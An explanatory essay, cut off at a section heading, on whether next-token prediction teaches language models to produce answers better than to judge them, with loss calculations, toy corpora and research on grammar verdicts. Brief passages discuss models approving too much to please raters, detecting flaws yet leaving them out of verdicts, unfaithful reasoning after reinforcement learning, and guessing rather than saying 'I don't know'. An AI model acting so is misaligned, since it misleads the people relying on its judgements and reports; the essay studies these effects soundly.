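# Next-token prediction and judgement: does training on text teach models to produce but not to evaluate?

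## What next-token prediction trains, and what counts as a verdict

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of writing, and the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all started that way. People use these systems to write, and increasingly to judge writing by marking answers, checking proofs and picking the better of two drafts. One argument holds that predicting text rewards plausible continuation and never rewards judging whether a text is right, so models should be better at writing than at evaluating. The best-known empirical claim of this kind is the generative AI paradox hypothesis of 2023, which holds that models learn to generate output without acquiring the understanding a person would need to produce something comparable.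 The strength of both claims depends on what exactly the training rewards and what counts as judging.

### Tokens and the probability of a text

A model predicts text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's full list of tokens typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model receives the word "strawberry" as one or more tokens rather than as ten letters, which is Barolo's explanation of why models until recently could not count its r's.

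Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text with the model, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

The same numbers also give a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

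p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. This is an identity and involves no approximation. Anything that predicts next tokens therefore also assigns a probability to every text one could feed it, including texts it would never write.

### The loss

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible. For a text it is

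L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token the model was certain of adds nothing. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one at 0.01 adds 4.61.

Here is the sum for "The capital of Australia is Canberra", counting each word as one token and using invented but not absurd probabilities.

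| Text so far | Token that occurred | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The capital | of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of | Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The capital of Australia | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The total loss is 13.82. The six probabilities multiply to one in a million, whose negative natural logarithm is also 13.82, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the text.

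Most of the loss in this example comes from words like "capital" and "Australia", where many continuations were possible. The geographical fact, "Canberra", accounts for 0.92 of it. Suppose that at this last position the model gave 0.30 to "Sydney" and spread the other 0.30 over the rest of the vocabulary. How it divided that 0.60 doesn't affect the loss. In Jurafsky and Martin's formulation, the target is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token, so the others drop out of the sum. The update then raises the probability of "Canberra", and the alternatives fall because probabilities must add up to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this implicit suppression with reinforcement learning, which often penalises bad choices explicitly. The update doesn't mark "Sydney" as a factual error, or as a different sort of mistake from "a".

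Nobody marks "Canberra" as true, either. If the writer had believed the capital was Sydney and written that instead, the loss at that position would have been 1.20, and the update would have raised the probability of "Sydney".

Over a whole corpus, next-token prediction trains a model to match frequencies, which is why *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially density estimation. Suppose 100 passages are identical up to "The capital of Australia is", and 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". The average loss at that position is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns them probabilities of exactly 0.70 and 0.30. A model that assigned 0.99 to "Canberra" and 0.01 to "Sydney" would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be more than twice as high, at 1.39. Real passages are rarely identical for long, and a model can lower its loss by using cues in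 the earlier text that distinguish an atlas from a careless forum post. But the feedback at each position depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that occurred, and this is the starting point for the argument that the loss never rewards judging.

At this stage, the model gets no feedback on its own writing. It predicts each token from the real text that comes before it, regardless of which tokens it would have chosen earlier. This practice is called teacher forcing.

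### Base models and post-trained models

This first phase, pretraining, produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model has learned to continue text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with "Canberra", but it may equally continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", since lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text.

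Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. This stage still uses the next-token loss, though Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that the loss counts only the tokens of the response. Next, in preference tuning, developers collect a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and train the model to raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The preferences come from people or, very often, from a second, smaller network trained to predict what people prefer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a calculation is correct or code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this method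 as a way to improve performance where factual correctness matters, as in mathematics and programming.

Almost every model the public uses is post-trained, and few people outside research have ever used a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as "generally not yet suited for specific, practical applications".

Post-training makes the evidence harder to interpret, because from preference tuning onwards, people or automated systems have judged whole answers and developers have adjusted the model accordingly. A commercial chatbot that judges well may have learned to do so after pretraining, and one that judges badly may do so because of post-training, since a model tuned to please raters could easily learn to approve of too much. Tests on base models isolate the effect of the next-token loss much better, and they are feasible because several developers release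 the base version alongside the post-trained one. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran their main experiments on base versions of the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Even base models don't isolate the effect perfectly. Chan and colleagues note that pretraining corpora now include synthetic text, and that some developers end pretraining with more selective, higher-quality data.

### Production and verdicts

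From here on, production means writing an answer, proof, story or other output in response to a prompt. A verdict is a judgement that a given output is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. The output may come from a person, another model or the model judging it.

Verdicts take several forms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the prompts researchers use by whether they ask for a score, a yes-or-no answer, a comparison of two options, or a multiple-choice answer. Written critiques and comparisons of probabilities are also verdicts. For example, a model could judge the answer "Sydney" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" by scoring it, saying whether it is correct, or comparing it with "Canberra".

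| Form of verdict | What the tester does | A correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Asks whether "Sydney" is right | "No" |
| Choice among candidates | Offers Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth | "Canberra" |
| Numerical score | Asks for a mark from 1 to 10 for accuracy | "1" |
| Written critique | Asks what, if anything, is wrong | "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra" |
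| Comparison of probabilities | Asks for no judgement; reads off the probability of each answer after the question | "Canberra" at 0.40 outranks "Sydney" at 0.30 |

The first four are explicit verdicts, which the model gives in words or by choosing a label. The last is an implicit verdict, which the tester infers from the probabilities. In practice the forms mix. For example, a typical scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model reason step by step before giving a mark from 1 to 10, so the critique can influence the mark.

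These forms of verdict do not all require the same ability. When a model chooses among four candidates, the tester has guaranteed that one is right, so the model can find it by ruling out the other three. With two candidates, it can pick the less bad one without recognising a good answer. A yes-or-no verdict on "Sydney" alone gives the model no other candidates to compare. Gu and colleagues cite work in which models agreed with human evaluators more closely when comparing two outputs than when scoring them one at a time, so any claim that models "can judge" or "cannot judge" should specify the form of verdict.

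An explicit verdict is also something the model produces, which complicates the distinction between production and verdict. Gu and colleagues define the whole procedure as a model generating text from two inputs, the thing to evaluate and a prompt around it. The model generates the "No" in the table token by token, just as it generated "Sydney". Production and verdict are therefore two kinds of task for one mechanism, and the mechanism alone doesn't determine whether a model will be equally good at both.

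### Chance level and the trivial judge

A score for judging means little without knowing what guessing would score. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions when half the answers being judged are right. It gets 25% when there are four options, as in MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 exam questions. When a model has to write the answer itself, the chance level is usually close to zero, because random words almost never answer a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" A model that writes the right answer 45% of the time and correctly judges answers as right or wrong 55% of the time may therefore look better at judging than at writing answers, even though its judging is only five points above chance.

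Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers make a judge's accuracy even harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions and gets 90 right. A judge that replies "right" every time, without reading the answers, scores 90%. Any real judge has to beat this baseline of always giving the more common verdict.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that the trivial judge cannot exploit. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, sensitivity and specificity. In the trivia case, sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge that always replies "right" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin flip. An equivalent statistic, Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which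 gives zero for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

One of their examples shows how badly plain accuracy can mislead. Two automatic judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% against 75%. A judge that always replied "no violation" would catch none of the violations, yet its plain accuracy would be 91.7%, higher than that of A or B.

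Comparisons between two candidates mostly avoid this problem, since exactly one of the pair is better. A model that always picks the first candidate without judging either will be right about 50% of the time, as long as the experimenters shuffle the order.

The problem is worst when a model judges its own answers, because the mix of right and wrong answers then depends on how well the model writes them. If 90% of its answers are correct, a judge that always replies "right" also scores 90%. If only 30% are correct, a judge that always replies "wrong" scores 70%, so the model seems 40 points better at judging than at writing, even though the judge never evaluates an answer.

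Does training on the next-token loss teach a model to judge better than chance and the trivial judge? If so, does it teach judging as effectively as writing?

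## The argument from the training objective

The argument that next-token prediction teaches models to write better than it teaches them to judge has three premises:

1. The loss rewards only the probability that the model placed on the token that occurred.
2. Nothing in the loss compares a text with a standard of correctness.
3. Training instils an ability only so far as the loss rewards it.

The conclusion is that production should outrun judging.

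Premises 1 and 2 follow from the formula, which gives a false "Sydney" in the corpus the same weight as a true "Canberra". Premise 3 is a claim about what neural networks learn, so the formula cannot establish it.

West and colleagues (2023) proposed the paradox hypothesis in *The Generative AI Paradox*, where they offer a version of this argument as one possible explanation of their results. They write that a generative objective explicitly encourages a model to reproduce its training distribution, "while only implicitly encouraging understanding if it furthers this goal". They did not test this explanation, but put it forward as a hypothesis for others to study. Their wording is also more careful than the three premises, because it allows that a model will learn to understand text wherever understanding lowers the loss, and leaves open how often that happens.

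They add that a language model learns from text by very many authors, and so tends towards behaviour that looks right for the distribution rather than for any individual author. This matters for judging because a person who answers a question and later marks someone else's answer draws on the same beliefs both times, whereas the answers and marks in a corpus usually come from different people.

### Three readings of "never rewards judging"

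The next-token loss contains some signal for verdicts, because people write verdicts down. The strongest form of the argument, that the loss contains no such signal, is therefore false. Corpora contain film reviews, referee reports, marked homework, errata and forum replies that begin "No, that's wrong". Suppose a pupil in a transcript says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the teacher's next word is "No". If teachers in such transcripts say yes and no equally often, a model that can't judge the answer can do no better than a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that recognises the mistake might give "No" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training therefore rewards judgement here, although nobody labelled anything for the model. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) cites a related 2021 finding by Saunshi and colleagues that next-word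 prediction helps with classifying texts when the classification can be recast as completing a sentence. For example, "Overall, the film was" continues differently after a glowing review than after a hostile one.

The loss rewards a model only for predicting the verdict some writer gave, right or wrong. But it treats answers the same way, so this alone is no reason to expect models to be worse at judging than at producing. For that, the verdicts in the corpus would have to be scarcer or less reliable than the answers.

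The phrase can also mean that no term in the loss makes a model's verdicts agree with its answers. This is also true, because the loss is a sum over token positions, and text that answers a question contributes different terms from text that grades an answer.

### A corpus that teaches a model to disagree with itself

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts about one question, Q, whose right answer is A. In 990 of them, someone answers Q: 693 people (70%) write A and 297 (30%) write B. In the other 10, a pupil answers B and a bystander says whether that is right. Six bystanders say yes and four say no. The two kinds of text open differently, so a model can tell them apart.

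The best possible model matches these frequencies, so it answers A with probability 0.70 and, when given the pupil's answer B, approves of it with probability 0.60. If it always gives its most probable response, it answers A and approves of B every time.

The table compares this model with one that has learned nothing about Q and splits its probability 50/50. Losses are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

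| Texts | Number | Lowest possible loss | Loss at 50/50 | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Q | 990 | 604.8 | 686.2 | 81.5 |
| Verdicts on B | 10 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Not knowing how people answer Q adds about 81 nats to the loss, and not knowing how they judge B adds 0.2, roughly 400 times less. A network with limited capacity, or one early in training, therefore reduces its loss far more by learning the answers than by learning the judgements. Most of the difference comes from the number of texts, and the rest comes from the bystanders being more evenly split.

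A good judge would have a higher loss on this corpus than an ignorant one. A model that rejected B with probability 0.90 would have a loss of 14.2 on the ten verdicts, compared with 6.7 for the model that endorses B. Training would therefore push the first model back towards "yes".

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 6-to-4 split. If nine of the ten bystanders had said no, the same procedure would have produced a model that answers A and rejects B. Other numbers would even reverse the gap. If 70% of the people who answer repeat a popular myth, and most of the people who write verdicts are teachers who know better, the best model gives the mythical answer and marks it wrong. So the corpus shows that the loss permits a model to contradict itself, but the premises alone don't determine whether the model will be better at producing answers or at judging them.

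### How shared parameters can link answers and verdicts

A lookup table with a separate entry for every context could reach the lowest possible loss on this corpus. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so what it learns from one task can affect how it performs the other.

In the extreme case, a model has a single adjustable number, p, which is both its probability of answering A and its probability of saying "no" to B. The 693 answers of A and the 4 rejections of B push p up, and the 297 answers of B and the 6 endorsements of B push it down, so the best value is 697/1000, or 0.697. This model answers A and rejects B, because the answers far outnumber the bystanders' judgements. Its total loss is 613.4 nats, against 611.5 for the lookup table, so using one number for both tasks adds 1.9 nats, or about 0.3%.

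Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Using the same computation to answer and to judge saves parameters, because one rule (approve an answer if the network would itself have given it a high probability) can serve every question in the corpus, while a lookup table has to store a verdict for each question. The table also has no verdicts for questions that people in the corpus answer but never mark, which are probably the majority. The loss doesn't directly train the model's verdicts on those questions, so they depend on how it generalises from other text.

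Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small transformer in which one can watch such a link form. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random. Whether the first pair is true therefore tells the model how far to trust its own knowledge when it predicts the last token. With a very large number of possible attributes, the saving per text from working this out is

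H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which peaks at 0.69 nats when half the texts are true. At ρ = 0.99, the value in their main runs, it is only 0.06.

The network first memorised which attribute goes with which subject. Over a longer period of training, it came to represent true and false pairs differently enough for a linear classifier to separate them. In a simplified version, Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism. The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. When the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. Layer normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. The comparison therefore relies on the same facts that the network memorised to predict attributes.

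This helps only if false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked a corpus of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events had definitely not happened, and two events from the same article both fell into this group about twice as often as expected by chance, so the clustering is real but weak. In the small model, "true" also means "frequent in training", so a myth that most writers repeat would count as true. A tester can read the model's internal signal with a classifier, but having that signal is not the same as producing text that identifies a statement as false.

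Another of their results supports premise 3. When they trained the network only on true texts and let it learn where to direct its attention, it quickly stopped attending to the earlier pair and then failed on false texts. Checking for errors doesn't lower the loss when the corpus contains none.

### Abilities that follow the training data

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction), by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). They worked out what a system had to be good at during training and predicted its quirks from that. They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in internet text, on problems whose correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, on problems whose input is probable. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. A simple rule completely solves most of these, so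 probability should make no difference on them.

It made a large difference. The table gives some results for GPT-4. Rot-13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Pig Latin is a children's word game that rearranges the sounds of each word.

| Task | What varies | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
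| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 decoded a message that used a rarer shift of 12 places as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the effect of the answer's probability. The most probable output given the input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). For a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model has learned the cipher only approximately, several messages seem possible, and the second factor favours the one that is the most ordinary English.

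These results support a graded form of premise 3, in which a model does better at what its training rewarded more often. They don't support an all-or-nothing form, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that language models can't do certain tasks, only that some tasks are harder for them than others.

None of the eleven tasks requires a model to judge an answer, so any conclusion about judging is an extrapolation. Graded answers are presumably rarer in text than plain answers, which suggests that models will be worse at judging than at producing. But the probability of the output affected accuracy more than the probability of the input. GPT-4 counted a string of 30 letters correctly but also reported 30 for a string of 29, because 30 is much more common in text. To produce "29", a model must overcome that bias, but to judge "29" it only has to write "yes", because the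 unusual number is already in its input. Judging could therefore be easier than producing when the correct answer is an improbable output.

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4 was not one. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did much better overall, especially on rare tasks. But its accuracy at decoding the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

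A task's rarity now had almost no effect on o1's accuracy, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal one. When they made a sorting test harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It was right 99.9% of the time when it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens than when it used the first. Both results date from 2024, and the exact percentages are a poor guide to newer systems. The results show that heavy training on correct answers can reduce the traces of next-token prediction without removing them.

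### Predicting a text can demand more than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued against a related assumption, that predicting human text takes no more ability than writing it. His example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply 83 by 97 to get 8051, but a model that has read "8051" and has to predict "83" must factor the number, which is much harder. Yudkowsky concedes that no GPT will manage this for large primes, but he argues that the loss keeps rewarding improvement well beyond the ability of whoever produced the text.

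He makes a similar point about mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting which errors a person will make, whereas the person only has to make them. A model that reproduces an error while imitating someone is therefore not necessarily as prone to that error as the person is.

The text after a flawed proof often depends on whether a referee spotted the flaw. A model that can find the flaw can give the referee's complaint a high probability, while a model that can't must spread its probability over every complaint a referee might make. The loss therefore rewards finding flaws, because that helps predict what referees write. It also rewards predicting which flaws referees will miss, so training could easily produce a model that detects flaws but leaves them out of its verdicts.

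Premise 3 therefore has two meanings, and the argument needs both. If an ability counts as rewarded only when some position in the corpus directly requires it, premise 3 is false, since the small transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues learned to separate true from false although no position in its training texts required that. If an ability counts as rewarded whenever it helps to predict anything, premise 3 is quite plausible. But the loss then rewards judging in a great many places, so models end up better at producing than at judging only if those rewards are too small or too hard to obtain. This is a quantitative question, which can't be answered from the form of the loss.

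Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that one can't infer much about the loss a particular network will reach from the lowest possible loss, which limits how far this reply goes. Factoring large numbers would also lower the loss, but models don't learn to do it. Readers also disputed his claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that being human has no fixed ceiling either, but the point about judging doesn't depend on that claim.

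### What theorems say about generating and judging

Something like the original argument holds in one formal setting. An adversary secretly picks one "language", here a set of correct statements, from a known list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that for any countable list of candidates, an algorithm can eventually generate only correct new statements.

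*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that sees the same correct statements and has to decide whether a model's set of outputs contains anything incorrect. The paper proves that this is possible only when the detector could work out which language the adversary picked, which classical results rule out for most lists of candidate languages. If the detector also sees incorrect statements labelled as incorrect, detection becomes possible for every countable list.

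A small case shows the reason for the asymmetry. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only strings of even length, and every example so far has had even length. A generator can safely keep producing even-length strings, because they are correct either way. But a judge shown an odd-length string could be wrong whether it accepts or rejects it.

The theorem lends less support to the argument than it seems to. Karbasi and colleagues treat pretraining data as containing only correct statements, but real corpora contain errors, and some of those errors come with corrections, which are the labelled examples that make detection possible. The impossibility result also concerns unlimited sets of outputs. For any single statement, a detector that answers "incorrect" until the statement appears among the examples is eventually right, although there is no way to tell when it has waited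 long enough. Finally, the generator in the theorem may keep to one part of the language, while next-token prediction penalises a model for assigning low probability to any text that occurs. Karbasi and colleagues note that generating with breadth is harder, and in some cases as hard as identifying the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks between generation and identification, ordered by how much of the language the generator must cover.

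A result that points the other way comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They turn a base model into a judge by calling a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The test is an even mix of valid texts and errors drawn at random. They then prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ,

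where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. When the last two terms are negligible, a model that generates errors 10% of the time yields a judge that is wrong at most 5% of the time. In this sense a good generator can't be a bad judge.

The judge in the proof gives only implicit verdicts, though, and the model isn't guaranteed to give the same verdicts in words. Errors drawn at random are also easier to spot than the plausible ones that matter in practice. Finally, the proof assumes error-free training data. In the toy corpus, the wrong answer B has a probability of 0.30, which would far exceed any threshold designed to catch rare mistakes.

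Wang's paper gives different guarantees for generation and classification. For generation, a model with a small prediction error will put nearly all its probability on plausible continuations, provided that the contexts it creates resemble those it trained on. A continuation is plausible if it has some real chance of occurring in the corpus, so both A and B qualify.

For classification, Wang bounds how far a linear probe falls short of the best possible classifier. A linear probe is a small extra model trained on labelled examples, with the network's internal representations as input. The labels here apply to single tokens, such as whether "Jordan" in "traveled to Jordan" is a place. The bound also depends on how well the labels align with what the network has learned from token prediction, and it guarantees little if they align badly. Token prediction therefore provably helps someone train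 a classifier from labelled examples, but the theorem does not guarantee that the model will soundly judge whole answers when someone simply asks it to.

### After post-training

Premises 1 and 2 describe the next-token loss, and they stop being true of the training as a whole once developers move on to preference tuning or reinforcement learning. So one can't predict from the next-token loss alone whether a commercial chatbot will be better at producing or at judging, or by how much. McCoy and colleagues likewise conclude from their tests of o1 that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation that went into the system.

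The argument suggests checking which outputs earned the reward. Wang analyses a stylised form of post-training that multiplies each option's old probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales, where λ controls how closely the model must stay to the pretrained model. In the toy corpus, suppose λ = 0.5 and being right earns a reward of 1. If developers reward only answers to Q, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.95, but the probability of endorsing B stays at 0.60, so the model's judgement does not improve. If they also reward verdicts, the probability of rejecting B rises from 0.40 to 0.83. This calculation treats the two contexts as separate. In a network that shares parameters between them, rewarding answers might or might not improve the verdicts.

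Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for its final answers can fail to improve other parts of its output. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters models' reasoning to test whether the rest of the output stays consistent with it, found that post-training with reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. The paper suggests that a model rewarded for correct answers can earn that reward even when its reasoning is incoherent. The benchmark doesn't test models' verdicts, but a model's checks on its own work are part of the reasoning that such a reward doesn't assess.

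Kalai and colleagues identify a similar omission in how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. The model may estimate its chances accurately, but optimising for such a score doesn't reward it for using that estimate to decide whether to answer.

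## Implicit verdicts in probabilities and explicit verdicts in words

A model that gives "Paris" more probability than "Lyon" after "The capital of France is" has implicitly ranked the two answers. That ranking doesn't guarantee that the model will say Lyon is wrong when asked. Much of the dispute over whether predicting text teaches judging depends on whether the ranking or the reply counts as a verdict.

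### One pair of sentences, measured twice

Here are both measurements for an imaginary model, with invented probabilities.

| What the tester reads off | "The capital of France is Paris" | "The capital of France is Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the city, given the words before it | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Probability of replying "Yes" to "Is this sentence true?" | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Probability of replying "No" | 0.20 | 0.45 |

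The model's implicit verdict is correct, since it gives Paris 60 times the probability of Lyon. Its explicit verdict on Lyon is wrong, because its most likely reply to both sentences is "Yes". But "Yes" is still more likely for Paris than for Lyon, so a tester can find the correct ranking by comparing the two "Yes" probabilities instead of reading only the replies.

Researchers often read the probability the model assigns to "Yes" instead of having it write an answer. The verdict is still explicit, because the model is choosing a label in reply to a question.

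### Length and word frequency

The probability of a text depends on a lot besides whether it is right. By the chain rule, every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so long sentences tend to lose to short ones. Take two ways of finishing "The capital of France is", with each word or punctuation mark as one token:

- "Lyon." has probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- "Paris, which lies on the Seine." has probability 0.60 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.00013.

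The false sentence is now almost 40 times as probable as the true one, although the model still gives "Paris" 60 times the probability of "Lyon" at the one position where the geography matters. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens fixes this case, with −2.65 per token for Lyon and −1.12 for Paris. But padding can raise a sentence's average without making it any truer. If "Lyon" were followed by ", which lies on the Rhône." at the same probabilities, its average would rise from −2.65 to −1.63.

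Common words also have an advantage over rare ones. After "A young hare is called a", a model might give a probability of 0.25 to "bunny" and 0.15 to the correct word, "leveret", because few people write "leveret". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found a frequency effect in strings of random words, where neither of two possible last words was correct. They had matched the two words by the frequency of their dictionary forms, but one was on average more common in the exact form used. The models' probabilities slightly favoured the more common word, but their replies to questions did not.

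The standard remedy is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" are the same length and differ in one very common word, so most of the distortion cancels. Minimal pairs are easy to write for grammar, the area where researchers have compared implicit and explicit verdicts most carefully.

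### Asking models about grammar

By 2023 several linguists had asked chatbots whether sentences were grammatical, received bad answers, and concluded that the models had a poor grasp of language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether bad answers justify that conclusion. They used four tasks:

1. Predict the last word of a sentence.
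2. Choose the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" (395 pairs).
3. Decide whether a single sentence is good English.
4. Choose the better of two sentences (735 minimal pairs, which also supplied the sentences for task 3).

For each task, they read the model's probabilities directly and also gave the model the task as a question or instruction in three different wordings.

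Comparing probabilities was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model questions. The two methods also agreed less as the tasks and wordings moved further from plain next-word prediction. Every model that judged grammar better than chance when asked was more accurate when it compared two sentences than when it judged one alone. Task 3 somewhat favours the probability method, which compared both sentences of a pair while the questions presented them one at a time. Task 4 removes that advantage, and the probability method was still generally more accurate. The exception was a small trial in Mandarin, where one GPT-3.5 model chose the better sentence 80% of the time when asked and 60% of the time by probability.

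Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the grammar. They suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its replies as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction makes no sense for language models, because people make slips that they can correct with more time, while a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Hu and Levy point out that worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can also correct a model's errors.

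Their six models are a weak test of next-token prediction, though, because only one, an early GPT-3 model, comes close to a pure next-token predictor. The other two OpenAI models had post-training, and the three Flan-T5 models were trained to fill gaps in text and then instruction-tuned.

Song and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 21 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight wordings of the question. Every model beat chance by both methods. The probabilities were more accurate than the replies in models below 70 billion parameters, as in the earlier work, but less accurate in models at or above that size. Song and colleagues suspect that larger, newer models understand the questions better. Post-training may explain part of the difference, because the comparison included two of the large models only in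 instruction-tuned form and the small OLMo models only as base models.

A model can be accurate by both methods and still give inconsistent verdicts, if it makes different mistakes with each. Song and colleagues measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They found a kappa of around 0.25. For example, suppose both methods are right on 85% of pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on about 81%.

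### Do the replies report the probabilities?

When a person says that a sentence sounds wrong, linguists take this as a report on the grammar in that person's head. If a model's replies about sentences were reports of this kind, they should match its own probabilities better than another model's. But any two models with different training differ in many ways, so a model's replies could match its own probabilities better just because both come from the same model.

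Song and colleagues got around this problem by comparing nearly identical models. The OLMo developers had trained several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random seed and with it the order of the data. Across all the sentence pairs, an OLMo model's replies correlated at about 0.36 with the probabilities of the other OLMo models, and using its own probabilities instead raised the correlation by less than 0.001. Among all 21 models, on the 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In some prompts, the researchers directly asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce. They found the same pattern for word prediction.

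*Looking Inward* (2024) had reported the opposite, that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. However, those models had been fine-tuned to predict their own outputs, and Song and colleagues object that the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. *Looking Inward* also reports that the advantage disappeared for long responses, and that the models were no better than others at predicting whether a hint would sway their answers. Song and colleagues allow that another setting could still reveal introspection, since they have a null result and tested no closed models.

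As the previous section described, a network could save parameters by approving an answer whenever it would have given that answer a high probability itself. If models judged grammar this way, their replies would correlate strongly with their probabilities. The correlation of 0.36 suggests that they mostly do something else, even though both methods pick the grammatical sentence well above chance.

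### Agreement over every candidate answer

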